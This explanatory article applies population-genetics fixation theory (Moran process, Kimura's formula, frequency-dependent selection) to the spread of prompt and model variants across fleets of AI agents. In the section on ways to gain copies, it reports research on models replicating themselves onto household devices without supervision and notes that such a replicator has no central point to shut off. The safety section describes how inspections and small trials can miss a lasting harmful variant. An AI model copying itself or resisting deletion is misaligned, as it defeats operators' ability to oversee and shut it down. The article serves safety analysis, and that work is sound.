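# Fixation and coexistence of slightly better AI agent variants

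## Agents, variants and how a variant spreads

An AI agent is a language model that works through tasks by itself, following written instructions (its system prompt) and using tools such as a database search or a refund form. Companies seldom run just one copy, and a firm that uses an agent to answer customers runs thousands. The copies start out alike, but people edit prompts, swap models and add tools, and a changed version may then run beside the old one. Biologists have long studied a similar situation in population genetics, the study of how inherited differences spread or die out.

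A hypothetical company runs 5,000 copies of a support agent. The typical copy completes 80 of every 100 tasks. One copy completes 82 because its prompt has an extra sentence telling it to look up the customer's order before answering. What happens to that copy, and to the extra sentence?

A single sentence in a prompt can plausibly change how an agent behaves. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes the support agents of the bank Nubank. When the team moved one agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, it stopped checking customer data before replying unless the prompt explicitly required it. Adding one instruction restored the behaviour.

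### A variant and its possible fates

The copy with the extra sentence is a *variant*, a version of an agent that differs from others in something its copies inherit, such as its prompt, its tools or its weights (the numbers inside the model that training sets). Its *parent* is the established version that someone modified to make it, and that it now competes with. The variant's *share*, which biologists call its frequency, is its fraction of the two populations combined, here 1 in 5,000, or 0.02 percent.

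If the company never replaces a copy, the variant stays at 1 in 5,000 indefinitely, even though it completes two more tasks in a hundred than its parent. Suppose instead that every day the company switches off 50 copies at random and replaces them with duplicates of the remaining ones, choosing which to duplicate in proportion to the tasks they complete. The variant then has a 1 percent chance of being removed each day and about a 1.025 percent chance of being duplicated. For a parent copy, both chances are about 1 percent.

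The *selection coefficient* is the variant's growth rate minus the parent's. In this example it is 0.025 percent per day, or 2.5 percent per generation if a generation is the 100 days the company takes to replace as many copies as it runs. A selection coefficient is therefore hard to interpret without its unit of time.

A single copy can be lost even when its coefficient is positive. In about 49 cases out of 100, the variant is removed before it is copied, and the extra sentence is lost with it. This is *drift*, the random change in shares caused by chance in which individuals are copied and which are removed. If 2,000 copies carried the sentence, a few unlucky removals would hardly change its share. In *Emergent frequency-dependent selection predicts mutation outcomes in complex ecological communities*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) stress the same difficulty for living things, where a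 new mutant line often begins with one individual, so luck in births and deaths dominates its early history.

If the variant survives this stage, it may go on to *fixation*, where its share reaches 100 percent and the parent is gone. It may also stop short of that and settle into *coexistence*, where both remain for a long time. This can happen when each version does better while it is rare, so that neither can easily push the other out. Suppose the order database slows down when many copies query it. While the variant is rare, its look-ups are quick and it beats the parent. Once nearly every copy performs the look-up, queries time out, and the parent completes more tasks because it answers without looking anything up.

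*Persistence* is a looser term that covers both fixation and coexistence. A variant persists if it is still present after a stated time, such as a year. Someone who only wants to know whether a behaviour will still be around next year may not need to distinguish between the two.

### What natural selection requires

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard three conditions for selection, which go back to the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must vary, they must pass their differences on, and the differences must affect how many copies they leave. The support agents in this example meet all three only because the company, under its replacement rule, copies good performers more often.

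An agent's duplicates inherit only some of the causes of its success. A copy that happened to get easy customers this week has a good record, but its duplicates will not get the same customers. They do inherit the sentence in its prompt. They may also inherit what it has learned on the job, if it writes this to a memory file and the operator duplicates the file too. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), which matches terms from evolutionary biology with their counterparts in AI, classes learned improvements that later models or agents inherit as Lamarckian evolution, the inheritance of acquired characteristics.

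Pilgrim and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows what happens without the third condition. Twenty agents worked on arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. All used the same model and differed only in their prompts. In one set of runs, two random agents left each round, and each newcomer received a reworded copy of a randomly chosen agent's prompt. Prompts varied and newcomers inherited them, but no prompt was more likely than another to leave copies. Even so, drift left an average of only 6.7 of the 20 founding agents with any descendants after 25 rounds.

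In a second set of runs, agents paid for every token (roughly, every word fragment) they produced. Bankrupt agents left, and newcomers took their prompts from the five most profitable survivors. On average, 1.3 founders still had descendants at the end, and in 8 of 10 runs the whole final population came from a single founder. In those runs a family line reached fixation rather than one exact prompt, because every copy was reworded somewhat. The comparison with the first set is a warning that a prompt can become common in a small population through merit or luck, and that its present share is not enough to tell which.

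The conditions can also fail, as they do when a company leaves all its agents running. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) therefore treats heredity, variation and selection among language models as explicit assumptions, and derives evolutionary results only where they hold. People disagree about whether AI systems in general will come to meet the conditions outside anyone's control, but one can usually check whether a particular group of agents meets them.

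### Four ways to gain copies

"Unequal copying" covers several quite different processes, and the same extra sentence could spread through any of them.

**The agent copies itself.** *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) defines self-replication as an agent setting up a working replica of itself on other machines, including weights, application code and runtime environment, without human supervision. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested models on the steps needed to do this on cheap household devices such as TV boxes. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in these simplified evaluations. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer completed many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to close that gap by the end of 2026 if they kept improving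 at their past rate, and thought the resulting replicator might take days to double. A variant slightly better at finding new devices, or slightly harder to delete, would leave more copies without anyone choosing it.

**An operator rolls it out.** The operator is the company or person who decides which agents to run, copy, update or withdraw. Nubank's card-delivery agent, which handles customers' questions about where their bank cards are, is a real example similar to the invented case. Gupta and colleagues deployed 10 variants of it. Each started with 1 percent of customer traffic, and the team then widened its use, dropping variants that scored badly in evaluation. The best versions raised a customer-satisfaction score by 37 percentage points over the first version, while another barely improved it.

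On this route, a variant's share stays at 1 percent until somebody decides to expand it, and then it jumps instead of growing one copy at a time. Luck still plays a role, mostly by affecting the measurements. A good variant can test poorly for a week and never be tested again.

**Customers choose it.** If the invented company sold both versions to online shops, the number of copies of each would depend on the shops' orders. The two additional completed tasks would then help the better version spread only to the extent that shops noticed them and cared about them more than about price or habit. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates a related process with 512 users, each of whom picks a model for an assistant and gives it a general attitude. Users with poor results tend to copy the choices of users with better ones. Because better results make copying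 more likely but don't guarantee it, an inferior choice sometimes spreads.

**Others imitate its prompt or strategy.** Developers already do this on a large scale with agent skills, which are files of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) counts over 2 million listings on one marketplace, four times as many as six months earlier, and finds that people reuse skills largely by copying and modifying the files. *Skill Constellations* (2026) traces 2,193,119 skill adoptions across GitHub. One skill, a set of web design guidelines, reached 972 adopters through a chain of copies 12 generations long.

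Agents also copy one another, and not always with good judgment. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) reports that in a search game on a network, language-model agents in their default form copied others 77 percent of the time, while human players did so 54 percent of the time. The correlation between copying and payoff was only 0.25 for these agents, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for two kinds of agent built on statistical search rules. When copying is this weakly related to payoff, a strategy can become common without being any better.

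Imitation also spreads parts of agents. A rival company might paste the look-up sentence into an agent with a different model and tools. Only the sentence has spread in that case, so it makes sense to count the agents that carry it.

The biological formulas assume something like the first route. In them, new individuals come from existing ones through many separate chance events, and a better variant has slightly better odds at each event. The invented company's daily replacements also fit this assumption, even though the operator does the copying, because the rule picks copies individually and at random. Customer choice and imitation come fairly close when many people decide independently. A roll-out that moves thousands of copies in one afternoon does not fit the assumption.

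### Why the outcome matters for safety

Operators test new variants while they are rare. Nubank, for example, starts new versions at 1 to 5 percent of traffic so that a faulty one affects few customers. But such a test measures the variant only in a population made up almost entirely of its parent. In the support example, the look-up sentence would easily pass a trial at 1 percent because it causes trouble with the database only when most copies use it. An error also affects more requests after fixation. If one copy in 5,000 misreads a certain kind of refund request, most such requests go to copies that handle them correctly, but after fixation every copy makes the same mistake.

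A trait can also spread because it comes with better ones. At Nubank, the variant built on GPT-5 failed less often than the GPT-4.1 variant on every evaluation except the one for wordiness. An operator who adopts the GPT-5 variant for its other improvements also gets wordier answers.

Pilgrim and colleagues produced a much worse case of this. In their market that charged for tokens, accuracy fell from 37 percent to 10 percent over 25 rounds, although no rule rewarded wrong answers. Prompts that told the agent to skip its working saved money, but without it the model made arithmetic mistakes. The agents did not know the payment rule and received no feedback, so looking for bad intentions in a single agent would not have revealed the problem, which was caused by the market's selection of prompts. The experiment is deliberately artificial, with one model and one kind of task, but pressure to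 use fewer tokens is common in commercial systems.

When variants coexist, checks on the typical agent can miss a lasting minority. Suppose a variant holds a share of 2 percent and reveals private customer data in 5 percent of its conversations, while the parent never does. The rate across all conversations is then 0.1 percent, which is easy to mistake for noise. An inspector who examines 20 copies at random has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no copy of the variant, and would need to examine 149 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

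Removing the minority variant may be harder than finding it. If the variant does best when it is rare, any copies that a clean-up misses are left in conditions that favour them, and their share rises again. With self-copying agents, there may be nowhere to run a clean-up from; Zhou and Freeman point out that a replicator spread over household devices has no central point to shut off. Imitated skills are also hard to repair, because copies almost never change when the original does, according to *Skill Constellations*, so a fix at the source rarely reaches them. Checking skills before they spread works better, provided the checkers know where people copy from. Reviewing the 100 repositories that the study's model ranked highest would have prevented 14.9 percent of later adoptions of high-risk skills, against 0.5 percent for the 100 repositories with the most user stars.

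The same reasoning applies to traits that an operator wants. A safety fix is also a variant, and if it makes an agent slightly slower or less popular with customers, it may fail to spread or may settle at well below 100% of agents.

Much depends on whether a small advantage leads to loss, fixation or coexistence. Biology offers fairly exact answers for organisms that reproduce themselves. A formula that the geneticist Motoo Kimura published in 1962 gives the probability of fixation for a mutant whose advantage stays constant. Li and colleagues find that when a population lives among many other species, its surroundings tend to reduce a mutant's advantage as the mutant spreads. This lets parent and mutant coexist for long periods and makes fixation much rarer for moderately beneficial mutants. It is an open question how far these results apply when an operator can copy an agent ten thousand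 times in a minute, or withdraw it just as fast.

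## Kimura's formula for a variant with a constant advantage

The hypothetical company's daily replacements resemble the Moran process, a standard model in population genetics that replaces one copy at a time. Patrick Moran proposed it in 1958 by modifying an older model in which a whole generation reproduced at once.

### The Moran process

The population has a fixed size N and holds two types, here the variant and its parent. One step goes as follows.

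1. Pick one copy for removal, with every copy equally likely.
2. Pick one copy to duplicate into the gap, drawing from the population as it stood before the removal. Each variant copy has a weight of 1 + s in this draw and each parent copy has a weight of 1, where s is the selection coefficient.

The number of variant copies rises by one if a parent copy leaves and the newcomer is a variant. It falls by one in the opposite case, and otherwise stays the same. With a single variant among 5,000 copies, the number doesn't change in about 9,996 of every 10,000 steps. When it does change, the odds of a rise against a fall are 1 + s to 1, whatever the variant's share.

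The variant is therefore in the position of a gambler who starts with one chip and bets one chip at a time on a slightly favourable coin, stopping only when broke or in possession of all N chips. With s = 0.01, the gambler wins 50.25 percent of the bets. The exact probability of fixation for i starting copies is

p_fix = (1 − (1 + s)^−i) / (1 − (1 + s)^−N)

For the extra sentence in the support agent's prompt, with i = 1, s = 0.025 per generation and N = 5,000, the fixation probability is 2.4 percent. The sentence is therefore lost more than 97 percent of the time, even though it improves the agent.

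### From single steps to a diffusion

That calculation depends on Moran's particular rule of replacement. The method in Kimura's *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population* (1962) needs only the mean and variance of the change in the variant's share f over one generation, which is N steps in the Moran process. If the population is large and the share changes little in each generation, we can treat the share as a continuous quantity that changes at random, with a steady push from selection. This kind of motion is called a diffusion.

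The push from selection is

M(f) = s f(1 − f)

The factor f(1 − f) appears because the share can change only when one type replaces the other, so both must be present. Selection moves the share fastest at 50 percent and very slowly near 0 or 100 percent.

Drift has no direction, but it adds a variance of

V(f) = f(1 − f) / N_eff

Here N_eff is the *effective population size*, the size of an idealised population that would show the same amount of drift as the real one. The idealised population is usually the Wright–Fisher model, in which N new copies replace the old ones each generation, and each new copy independently takes the type of a randomly chosen old one. N_eff equals N in this model by definition.

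A Moran population of the same size drifts twice as fast, so its N_eff is N/2. The extra randomness comes from differences in lifetime, since some copies vanish almost at once while others survive for several generations and leave many duplicates. *Bridging Wright-Fisher and Moran models* (Alexandre, Abbara and colleagues, 2024) covers the cases in between, where a fraction b of the population turns over at each step and N_eff = N/(2 − b). The company replaces 1 percent of its agents at a time, so its 5,000 copies have an N_eff of about 2,513, close to the 2,500 they would have under one-at-a-time replacement.

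Real populations usually have an N_eff well below their actual size, partly because their numbers fluctuate. A population that alternates between 1,000 and 50 individuals has an N_eff of about 95, because most of the drift happens in the generations of 50.

Suppose N_eff = 1,000, s = 0.01 and the variant has a share of 50 percent. In one generation, selection raises the share by 0.25 percentage points on average, while drift typically moves it by 1.6 points in either direction. But the gains from selection add up while the random moves partly cancel, so over several hundred generations selection has the larger effect, unless the variant has died out by then.

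### Solving for the probability of fixation

Let p(f) be the probability that a variant with share f eventually reaches fixation. One generation later, its share will be f + Δf and its probability of fixation will be p(f + Δf). The average of p(f + Δf) over all possible outcomes of that generation must equal p(f). If a variant has a 30 percent chance of fixation now, its chance will rise after a lucky generation and fall after an unlucky one, but the average must still be 30 percent.

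For small changes, p(f + Δf) is approximately p(f) + Δf p′(f) + ½(Δf)² p″(f), where p′ is the slope of the curve and p″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Taking the average and subtracting p(f) from both sides leaves

M(f) p′(f) + ½ V(f) p″(f) = 0

This is the Kolmogorov backward equation, in the form that applies when one waits as long as necessary for the outcome. Now put in the expressions for selection and drift. Both contain f(1 − f), which cancels, and what remains is

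p″(f) = −2 N_eff s p′(f)

The slope therefore shrinks exponentially as f increases, in proportion to exp(−2 N_eff s f). Two facts settle the rest: a variant with no copies cannot fix, so p(0) = 0, and a variant that has already taken over has fixed, so p(1) = 1. Adding up the slope from 0 to the starting share f0, and dividing by the total from 0 to 1, gives

p_fix = (1 − exp(−2 N_eff s f0)) / (1 − exp(−2 N_eff s))

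The exponents in Kimura's paper contain 4Ns where this version has 2 N_eff s. Kimura was writing about diploid organisms, which carry two copies of each gene. N individuals hold 2N gene copies, so drift adds a variance of only f(1 − f)/(2N), and the 2 becomes a 4. An agent runs one version of its prompt at a time, like a haploid organism, which has one set of genes, so the form with 2 applies here. Li and colleagues also use this form.

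People call this expression Kimura's formula, but for a constant advantage it agrees with what Fisher and Wright had found around 1930. Kimura contributed the general method.

### Neutral, nearly neutral and beneficial variants

The table applies the formula to a population of 1,000 copies whose effective size is also 1,000.

| Selection coefficient per generation | Starting from one copy | Starting from 1% | Starting from 5% |
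|---|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 2.3% | 11% |
| 0.01 | 2.0% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.05 | 9.5% | 63% | 99% |

A neutral variant, with s = 0, fixes with a probability equal to its starting share. Ewens (2006) explains why without calculus in the lecture notes *Mathematical Population Genetics*. After enough time, every copy in the population descends from a single starting copy. If no type has an advantage, each starting copy is equally likely to be that ancestor, so the variant's chance of fixing is the fraction of starting copies that belong to it.

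Variants with a very small s behave almost like neutral ones. When N_eff times s is well below 1, the formula is close to f0 + N_eff s f0(1 − f0), which is the neutral value plus a small correction. The correction is N_eff times the gain that selection produces in the first generation, a pattern the geneticist Alan Robertson had noticed in work on animal and plant breeding. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* (Joshi, Halder and colleagues, 2026) puts the boundary between luck and selection at an s of roughly 1/(2 N_eff). For an effective population size of 1,000, that is an advantage of 0.05 percent per generation.

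In a small population, selection barely favours a slightly better variant over a slightly worse one. With an effective size of 20, a single copy that is 1 percent better than its parent fixes 6.0 percent of the time, and one that is 1 percent worse fixes 4.1 percent of the time. With an effective size of 1,000, the better copy fixes 2 percent of the time and the worse one about 4 times in 100 billion. A small fleet can therefore easily end up running a slightly worse prompt, even if its replacement rule favours good performers.

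If N_eff times s is well above 1 and the variant starts from one copy, so that f0 = 1/N, the formula reduces to about 2s N_eff/N, or 2s if N_eff = N. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had derived 2s in 1927 in a different way. In his approach, each copy leaves a Poisson-distributed number of successors in the next generation, with a mean of 1 + s. A copy's line dies out if the lines of all its successors do, so the probability π that it never dies out satisfies 1 − π = exp(−(1 + s)π). For small s, the solution is π ≈ 2s.

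Much of the loss happens at the beginning. Joshi and colleagues calculate that a new mutant with a small advantage has about a 37 percent chance of leaving no successors in the first generation. A larger population does not help, because the risk comes from how few copies the mutant has, regardless of how many the parent has.

Haldane's figure strictly describes an infinite population, where a line must avoid loss forever to survive. The note *couple of notes on fixation prob. of beneficial allele* (2013) explains that in a finite population a line only has to reach every individual, because nothing then remains to displace it. Haldane's figure also omits the ratio N_eff/N. In a Moran population that ratio is one half, so a single copy fixes with probability s rather than 2s. This accounts for the support agent's fixation probability of 2.4 percent, given its s of 2.5 percent.

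### A worked example with a one percent advantage

Take N = N_eff = 1,000 again, with a variant that grows 1 percent faster than its parent per generation. Then 2 N_eff s = 20. For a single copy, f0 = 0.001 and

p_fix = (1 − exp(−0.02)) / (1 − exp(−20)) ≈ 0.0198

or about 2 percent. If the operator instead rolls the variant out to 5 percent of the fleet and then lets ordinary copying take over, f0 = 0.05. The numerator becomes 1 − exp(−1), and the probability of fixation rises to about 63 percent.

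The probability jumps because each of the 50 copies can be treated as having an independent 2 percent chance of founding a line that takes over. The chance that all 50 fail is about 0.98 to the power of 50, or 36 to 37 percent. To reach a 95 percent probability of fixation, the operator would have to start the variant at about 15 percent of the fleet. The larger roll-out does not improve the variant, but it gets it past the early stage at which good variants are usually lost.

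The starting share and the number of copies are not interchangeable when N_eff differs from N. A fleet of 2,000 under the Moran process also has an effective size of 1,000, but a single copy fixes only 1 percent of the time because it starts with half the share it would have in a fleet of 1,000. A 5 percent roll-out still has a 63 percent chance of fixation, but it now requires 100 copies.

How long does the takeover last? Once the variant is common, one can ignore chance and follow the average push, df/dt = s f(1 − f). Under this equation the ratio of variant to parent copies grows by a factor of exp(s) each generation. At 5 percent the ratio is 1 to 19, and at 95 percent it is 19 to 1, so it has to grow 361-fold. The time required is

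t = ln(361) / s = 5.89 / 0.01 ≈ 590 generations

That is about 19 months if a generation lasts a day, and under 25 days if it lasts an hour. For the support agents, with an s of 0.025 and generations of 100 days, the same increase takes about 236 generations, or more than 64 years, and the company will have abandoned both versions long before then.

Kimura and Ohta (1969), in *The Average Number of Generations until Fixation of a Mutant Gene*, used the same diffusion method to calculate the time to fixation when chance is included. Their best-known result is that a neutral mutant that reaches fixation takes about 4 N_eff generations on average in a diploid population. For haploids the average is 2 N_eff, or 2,000 generations in the example. Kimura (1970), in *The length of time required for a selectively neutral mutant to reach fixation*, derived the full distribution and found a standard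 deviation of 0.538 times the mean, which here is nearly 1,100 generations.

Most neutral variants never get that far. By Ewens's approximation, a single neutral copy in the example population either fixes or dies out after about 16 generations on average, nearly always the latter. Someone watching a fleet for a short time will therefore see many variants come and go, and occasionally one that lasts a very long time.

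With s = 0.01, the diffusion method gives a mean of about 700 generations for a single copy to reach fixation, in the cases where it does. That is little more than the 590 generations for the middle of the climb, because the rare survivors tend to be those that multiplied unusually fast at the start. *Mutation, drift and selection in single-driver hematologic malignancy* uses a simpler rule, 2 ln(N)/s, to estimate how many years a mutant line of blood-forming cells needs to take over a patient's bone marrow. The rule suits populations of billions of cells, but for 1,000 agents with a 1 percent advantage it gives about 1,380 generations, roughly twice the correct figure.

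### Kimura's general integral

Nothing in the backward equation requires a constant advantage. For any M and V that depend only on the share, Kimura's 1962 paper gives the solution as

p_fix = ∫₀^f0 G(x) dx / ∫₀¹ G(x) dx, where G(x) = exp(−∫₀ˣ 2M(y)/V(y) dy)

When s is constant, 2M/V equals 2 N_eff s, which gives the familiar formula. If the advantage changes with the variant's share f, we replace s with s(f) and recompute the integral, numerically if necessary. Kimura pointed out that the result holds for haploid and asexual organisms as well as diploid ones.

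The paper includes a case of frequency-dependent selection, although it arises from diploid genetics. Suppose a mutant gene gives an advantage s to individuals with two copies and sh to those with one. When the mutant is rare, nearly all its carriers have one copy, so its advantage is about sh. As it spreads, more carriers have two. At frequency f, its selection coefficient is s[h + (1 − 2h)f], which is linear in f.

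Li and colleagues also arrive at a straight line, s(f) = s_inv − ηf, where s_inv is the advantage of a very rare variant and η measures how much of that advantage disappears as the variant spreads. The two expressions match if s_inv = sh and η = s(2h − 1). Their extended formula is therefore an application of Kimura's method, and only the constant-s formula excludes frequency dependence. Li and colleagues add a cause that doesn't involve paired genes, the reaction of many surrounding species, and show how to calculate its strength.

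Geneticists had also studied cases where such a line crosses zero, so that parent and mutant tend towards a stable mixture. In diploids this occurs if individuals with one copy of the mutant gene do better than those with none or two. *Probability of Fixation and Mean Fixation Time of an Overdominant Mutation* (Nei and Roychoudhury, 1973) reports that the mutant's probability of fixation is generally much lower than that of a neutral gene if its share in the stable mixture is below 50 percent, though the effect can make fixation more likely if the share is above 50 percent.

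The integral also works for an advantage that grows as the variant spreads. For example, a compact message format might help an agent only if the agent it is talking to also uses it, so that s(f) = 0.01f. Mathematically, this is like Kimura's case of a completely recessive gene, which benefits only individuals with two copies. In a population with N = N_eff = 1,000, a single copy fixes about 0.36 percent of the time. That is higher than the neutral 0.1 percent but far below the 2 percent for a constant advantage of 0.01, because the format gives almost no advantage while it is rare, when it is most likely to be lost by chance.

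### What the constant-advantage formula assumes

**The formula assumes a constant advantage.** An advantage may change with the variant's share, and it may also vary over time. For instance, a week of unusual customer questions could favour or hurt every copy of a variant at once. Kimura modelled this by letting the advantage s vary at random from one generation to the next. When the fluctuations are small, they lower a single mutant's chance of fixation from about 2s to about 2s minus the variance of s.

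Larger fluctuations in a variant's advantage lower its chance of fixing further, even in a very large population. In Kimura's example the variance is ten times the average advantage, as when the average is 0.1 percent and the standard deviation is 10 percent. A variant that starts at a share of 1 percent then has only about a 3 percent chance of fixing. With a constant advantage, it would be nearly certain to fix in a large enough population.

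**The formula assumes that the population stays the same size.** Joshi and colleagues examine what happens if the population size changes as the mutant spreads, perhaps because the mutant uses fewer resources. An agent that costs less to run might have this effect if its operator responded by running more copies. The researchers find that changes early in the spread matter most. If the population grows while the mutant is still rare, drift soon weakens, which protects the mutant when it is most likely to be lost by chance.

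If a population of 100 grows in proportion to the mutant's share and would reach 100,000 at fixation, a single mutant with an advantage of 0.1 percent fixes about 11 percent of the time, compared with 1.1 percent if the population stayed at 100. Other patterns of growth help much less, and if a mutant shrinks the population early on, its fixation probability can fall below the usual 2s.

**Copying consists of many small, independent events.** If one random draw decides the type of a great many copies, the variant's share jumps in a way that the diffusion does not describe. This happens when an operator fills half a fleet from one template. Pacific oysters are a biological example, since a single parent can leave a large part of the next generation. Replacing many agents at once does not cause this problem if each new copy comes from its own random draw. Alexandre and colleagues show that,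 under this condition, going from one replacement at a time to a complete turnover only doubles N_eff.

**No other variant appears in the meantime.** The formula covers a contest between two types. *Modeling Evolution Using the Probability of Fixation* (McCandlish and Stoltzfus, 2014) reviews many models that treat evolution as a series of such contests, each finished before the next begins. Its rule of thumb for a diploid population is that 8N²u must be far below 1, where u is the rate of new mutations per gene copy. For the 1,000 agents, the equivalent is that far fewer than one new variant should appear in 2,000 generations.

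A company that keeps editing its prompts, as Nubank did with its ten variants of one agent, will not come close to that. When several good variants are present, they compete with one another as well as with the parent, so a variant that would have beaten the parent can lose to a better one. Biologists call this clonal interference. McCandlish and Stoltzfus complain that researchers often apply the one-at-a-time models as if they held everywhere, and argue for treating them as hypotheses to test. They also suggest that the same mathematics could cover inherited types that enter a population from outside, by migration or infection. A prompt copied from another company would be a similar case.

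In the models above, a type that has lost all its copies cannot return, because copies come only from existing copies and there is no mutation to recreate it. But a deleted prompt can return if someone kept the file or has the same idea again, and each return gives it another chance to fix. If that chance is 2 percent each time, a variant that reappears as a single copy has a 50 percent chance of having fixed after about 35 attempts, and a 95 percent chance after about 150.

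## When the advantage shrinks as the variant spreads

The extra sentence in the support agent's prompt helps less as more copies carry it, because their look-ups slow down the order database. A formula with a constant advantage cannot describe such a variant. The simplest one that can is the straight line of Li and colleagues:

s(f) = s_inv − ηf

Biologists call s_inv, the advantage of a very rare variant, its *invasion fitness*. The *feedback strength* η (eta) is how much that advantage falls as the variant's share f rises from 0 to 100 percent. Biologists call selection *frequency-dependent* if it changes with a type's share, and negative frequency-dependent if the type does worse as it spreads, which corresponds to a positive η.

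If s_inv = 0.01 and η = 0.04 per generation, the variant grows 1 percent faster than its parent while it is rare. Its advantage falls to 0.6 percent at a share of 10 percent and to zero at 25 percent. At 50 percent, the variant grows 1 percent more slowly than its parent.

A real database might perform well up to some load and then fail abruptly, which would bend the line. Li and colleagues get a straight line because they consider a mutant that interacts with its surroundings almost exactly as its parent does, in a community close to a steady state. For agents, the straight line is a first approximation, which an operator could check by measuring the variant's advantage at several shares.

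### Where the share comes to rest

Without chance, the share changes at the rate

df/dt = (s_inv − ηf) f(1 − f)

It stands still if the variant is absent (f = 0), if the parent is absent (f = 1), or if the advantage is zero, which happens at the balance share

f* = s_inv / η

When η is positive, this share lies between 0 and 100 percent only if s_inv is between 0 and η. A variant with s_inv above η keeps an advantage even when the parent is almost gone, so it takes over. A variant with a negative s_inv starts at a disadvantage that would grow if it spread, so it dies out.

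In the example, the balance share f* is 25 percent. The variant gains share at 20 percent and loses it at 30 percent, so parent and variant coexist. Near f*, the gap between the variant's share and f* closes at a rate of ηf*(1 − f*), or 0.75 percent per generation, so it halves about every 92 generations. If a clean-up cut the variant from 25 percent to 1 percent and ordinary copying then resumed, the variant would return to 20 percent after about 500 generations.

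### A variant that does better when it is common

When η is negative, a variant's advantage grows as it spreads. Suppose a new message format gives an agent a 1 percent growth disadvantage when nobody else understands it, but a 3 percent advantage once everyone uses it. Then s_inv = −0.01 and η = −0.04. The advantage is again zero at a 25 percent share, but the share now moves away from that point. The format declines if its share is below 25 percent and spreads until the old one is gone if its share is above.

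The balance share is now a threshold, which exists only if s_inv is between η and zero. A variant with a positive s_inv has no threshold to pass, and one with s_inv below η loses at every share.

A variant that starts far below the threshold seldom crosses it by chance. With N = N_eff = 1,000, a single copy of the new format reaches fixation 0.03 percent of the time, less than a third of the 0.1 percent for a neutral variant. The probability rises to 2.4 percent if the operator introduces the format at 5 percent, 49 percent if it starts at the threshold, and 91 percent if it starts at 40 percent. To make fixation likely, the operator therefore has to roll the format out somewhat beyond the threshold.

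*Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* similarly argues that mutations that help their carriers communicate fix less often and take longer to do so, because they may have no effect on fitness at first.

### The fixation formula with feedback

In Kimura's general integral, the drift term V(f) = f(1 − f)/N_eff stays as before, and the push of selection becomes M(f) = (s_inv − ηf) f(1 − f). The factor f(1 − f) cancels again, leaving

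2M/V = 2N_eff (s_inv − ηf)

Adding this up from 0 to x gives 2N_eff (s_inv x − ηx²/2). The function inside Kimura's integral is the exponential of minus that amount:

G(x) = exp(N_eff (ηx² − 2s_inv x))

Completing the square makes it easier to read. With α² = N_eff η and f* = s_inv/η, the exponent equals α²(x − f*)² − α²f*². The second term does not depend on x, so it cancels when one integral is divided by the other. The probability of fixation from a starting share f0 is therefore

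p_fix = ∫₀^f0 exp(α²(x − f*)²) dx / ∫₀¹ exp(α²(x − f*)²) dx

Li and colleagues write the same result with the imaginary error function, Erfi(x) = (2/√π) ∫₀ˣ exp(y²) dy, which most mathematical software can evaluate:

p_fix = [Erfi(αf*) − Erfi(α(f* − f0))] / [Erfi(αf*) + Erfi(α(1 − f*))]

The number α measures how strong the feedback is compared with drift. If α is far below 1, the formula gives nearly the same answers as the constant-advantage formula with s_inv in place of s. A small fleet can have a low α even when the feedback is substantial. With an effective size of 20 and η = 0.04, α² is only 0.8, and a single copy with s_inv = 0.01 fixes 4.6 percent of the time, compared with 6.0 percent without feedback.

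With an effective size of 1,000 and the same η, α² is 40 and the feedback is no longer negligible. The table gives results for one starting copy among 1,000. Its last column is the average number of generations from when the variant reaches its balance share until it or the parent disappears.

| Invasion fitness s_inv | Balance share f* | Fixation without feedback | Fixation with η = 0.04 | Average duration of coexistence |
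|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25% | 2.0% | 1.2 in 10 billion | 2,500 |
| 0.015 | 37.5% | 3.0% | 2 in a million | 27,000 |
| 0.02 | 50% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 690,000 |
| 0.025 | 62.5% | 4.9% | 4.7% | 27,000 |
| 0.03 | 75% | 5.8% | 5.7% | 2,500 |
| 0.05 | none | 9.5% | 9.4% | none |

At s_inv = 0.01, the upper integral covers only the range from 0 to 0.001, where the function is close to exp(40 × 0.25²) = exp(2.5), or about 12, so the integral is about 0.012. The lower integral runs to 1, where the function reaches exp(40 × 0.75²) = exp(22.5), or nearly 6 billion, and its total is about 100 million. Dividing 0.012 by 100 million gives 1.2 in 10 billion.

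At s_inv = 0.03 the function is instead largest near x = 0, so the narrow strip contributes about 5.7 million to a total of 100 million, and the probability of fixation is 5.7 percent. Tripling the initial advantage raises this probability about 500-million-fold.

A larger roll-out does little to help the weaker variant take over. A variant with a 1 percent advantage that starts at 5 percent of the fleet has a 63 percent chance of taking over without feedback, but only about a 4 in a billion chance with it. Even if the operator put the variant on 90 percent of the fleet, it would replace the remaining parents only about 0.4 percent of the time. Otherwise its share would fall back towards 25 percent.

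### Why the boundary lies at half the feedback strength

The fixation probability changes abruptly around s_inv = 0.02, which is η/2. To reach fixation, a variant passes through every share from 0 to 100 percent, and its average advantage over those shares is s_inv − η/2. If this average is negative, selection works against fixation overall, even though it favors the variant at first.

For a single starting copy with N = N_eff, and an s_inv clearly between 0 and η/2, the formula is close to

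p_fix ≈ 2(η − s_inv) exp(−2N_eff (η/2 − s_inv))

At s_inv = 0.01 this is 0.06 × exp(−20), again 1.2 in 10 billion. The gap between s_inv and η/2 is multiplied by the population size inside the exponential, so a variant slightly below the boundary may have a fair chance in a small fleet and practically none in a large one. (One line of the supplement to Li and colleagues' paper prints the exponent with its sign reversed, but their full formula agrees with the version above.)

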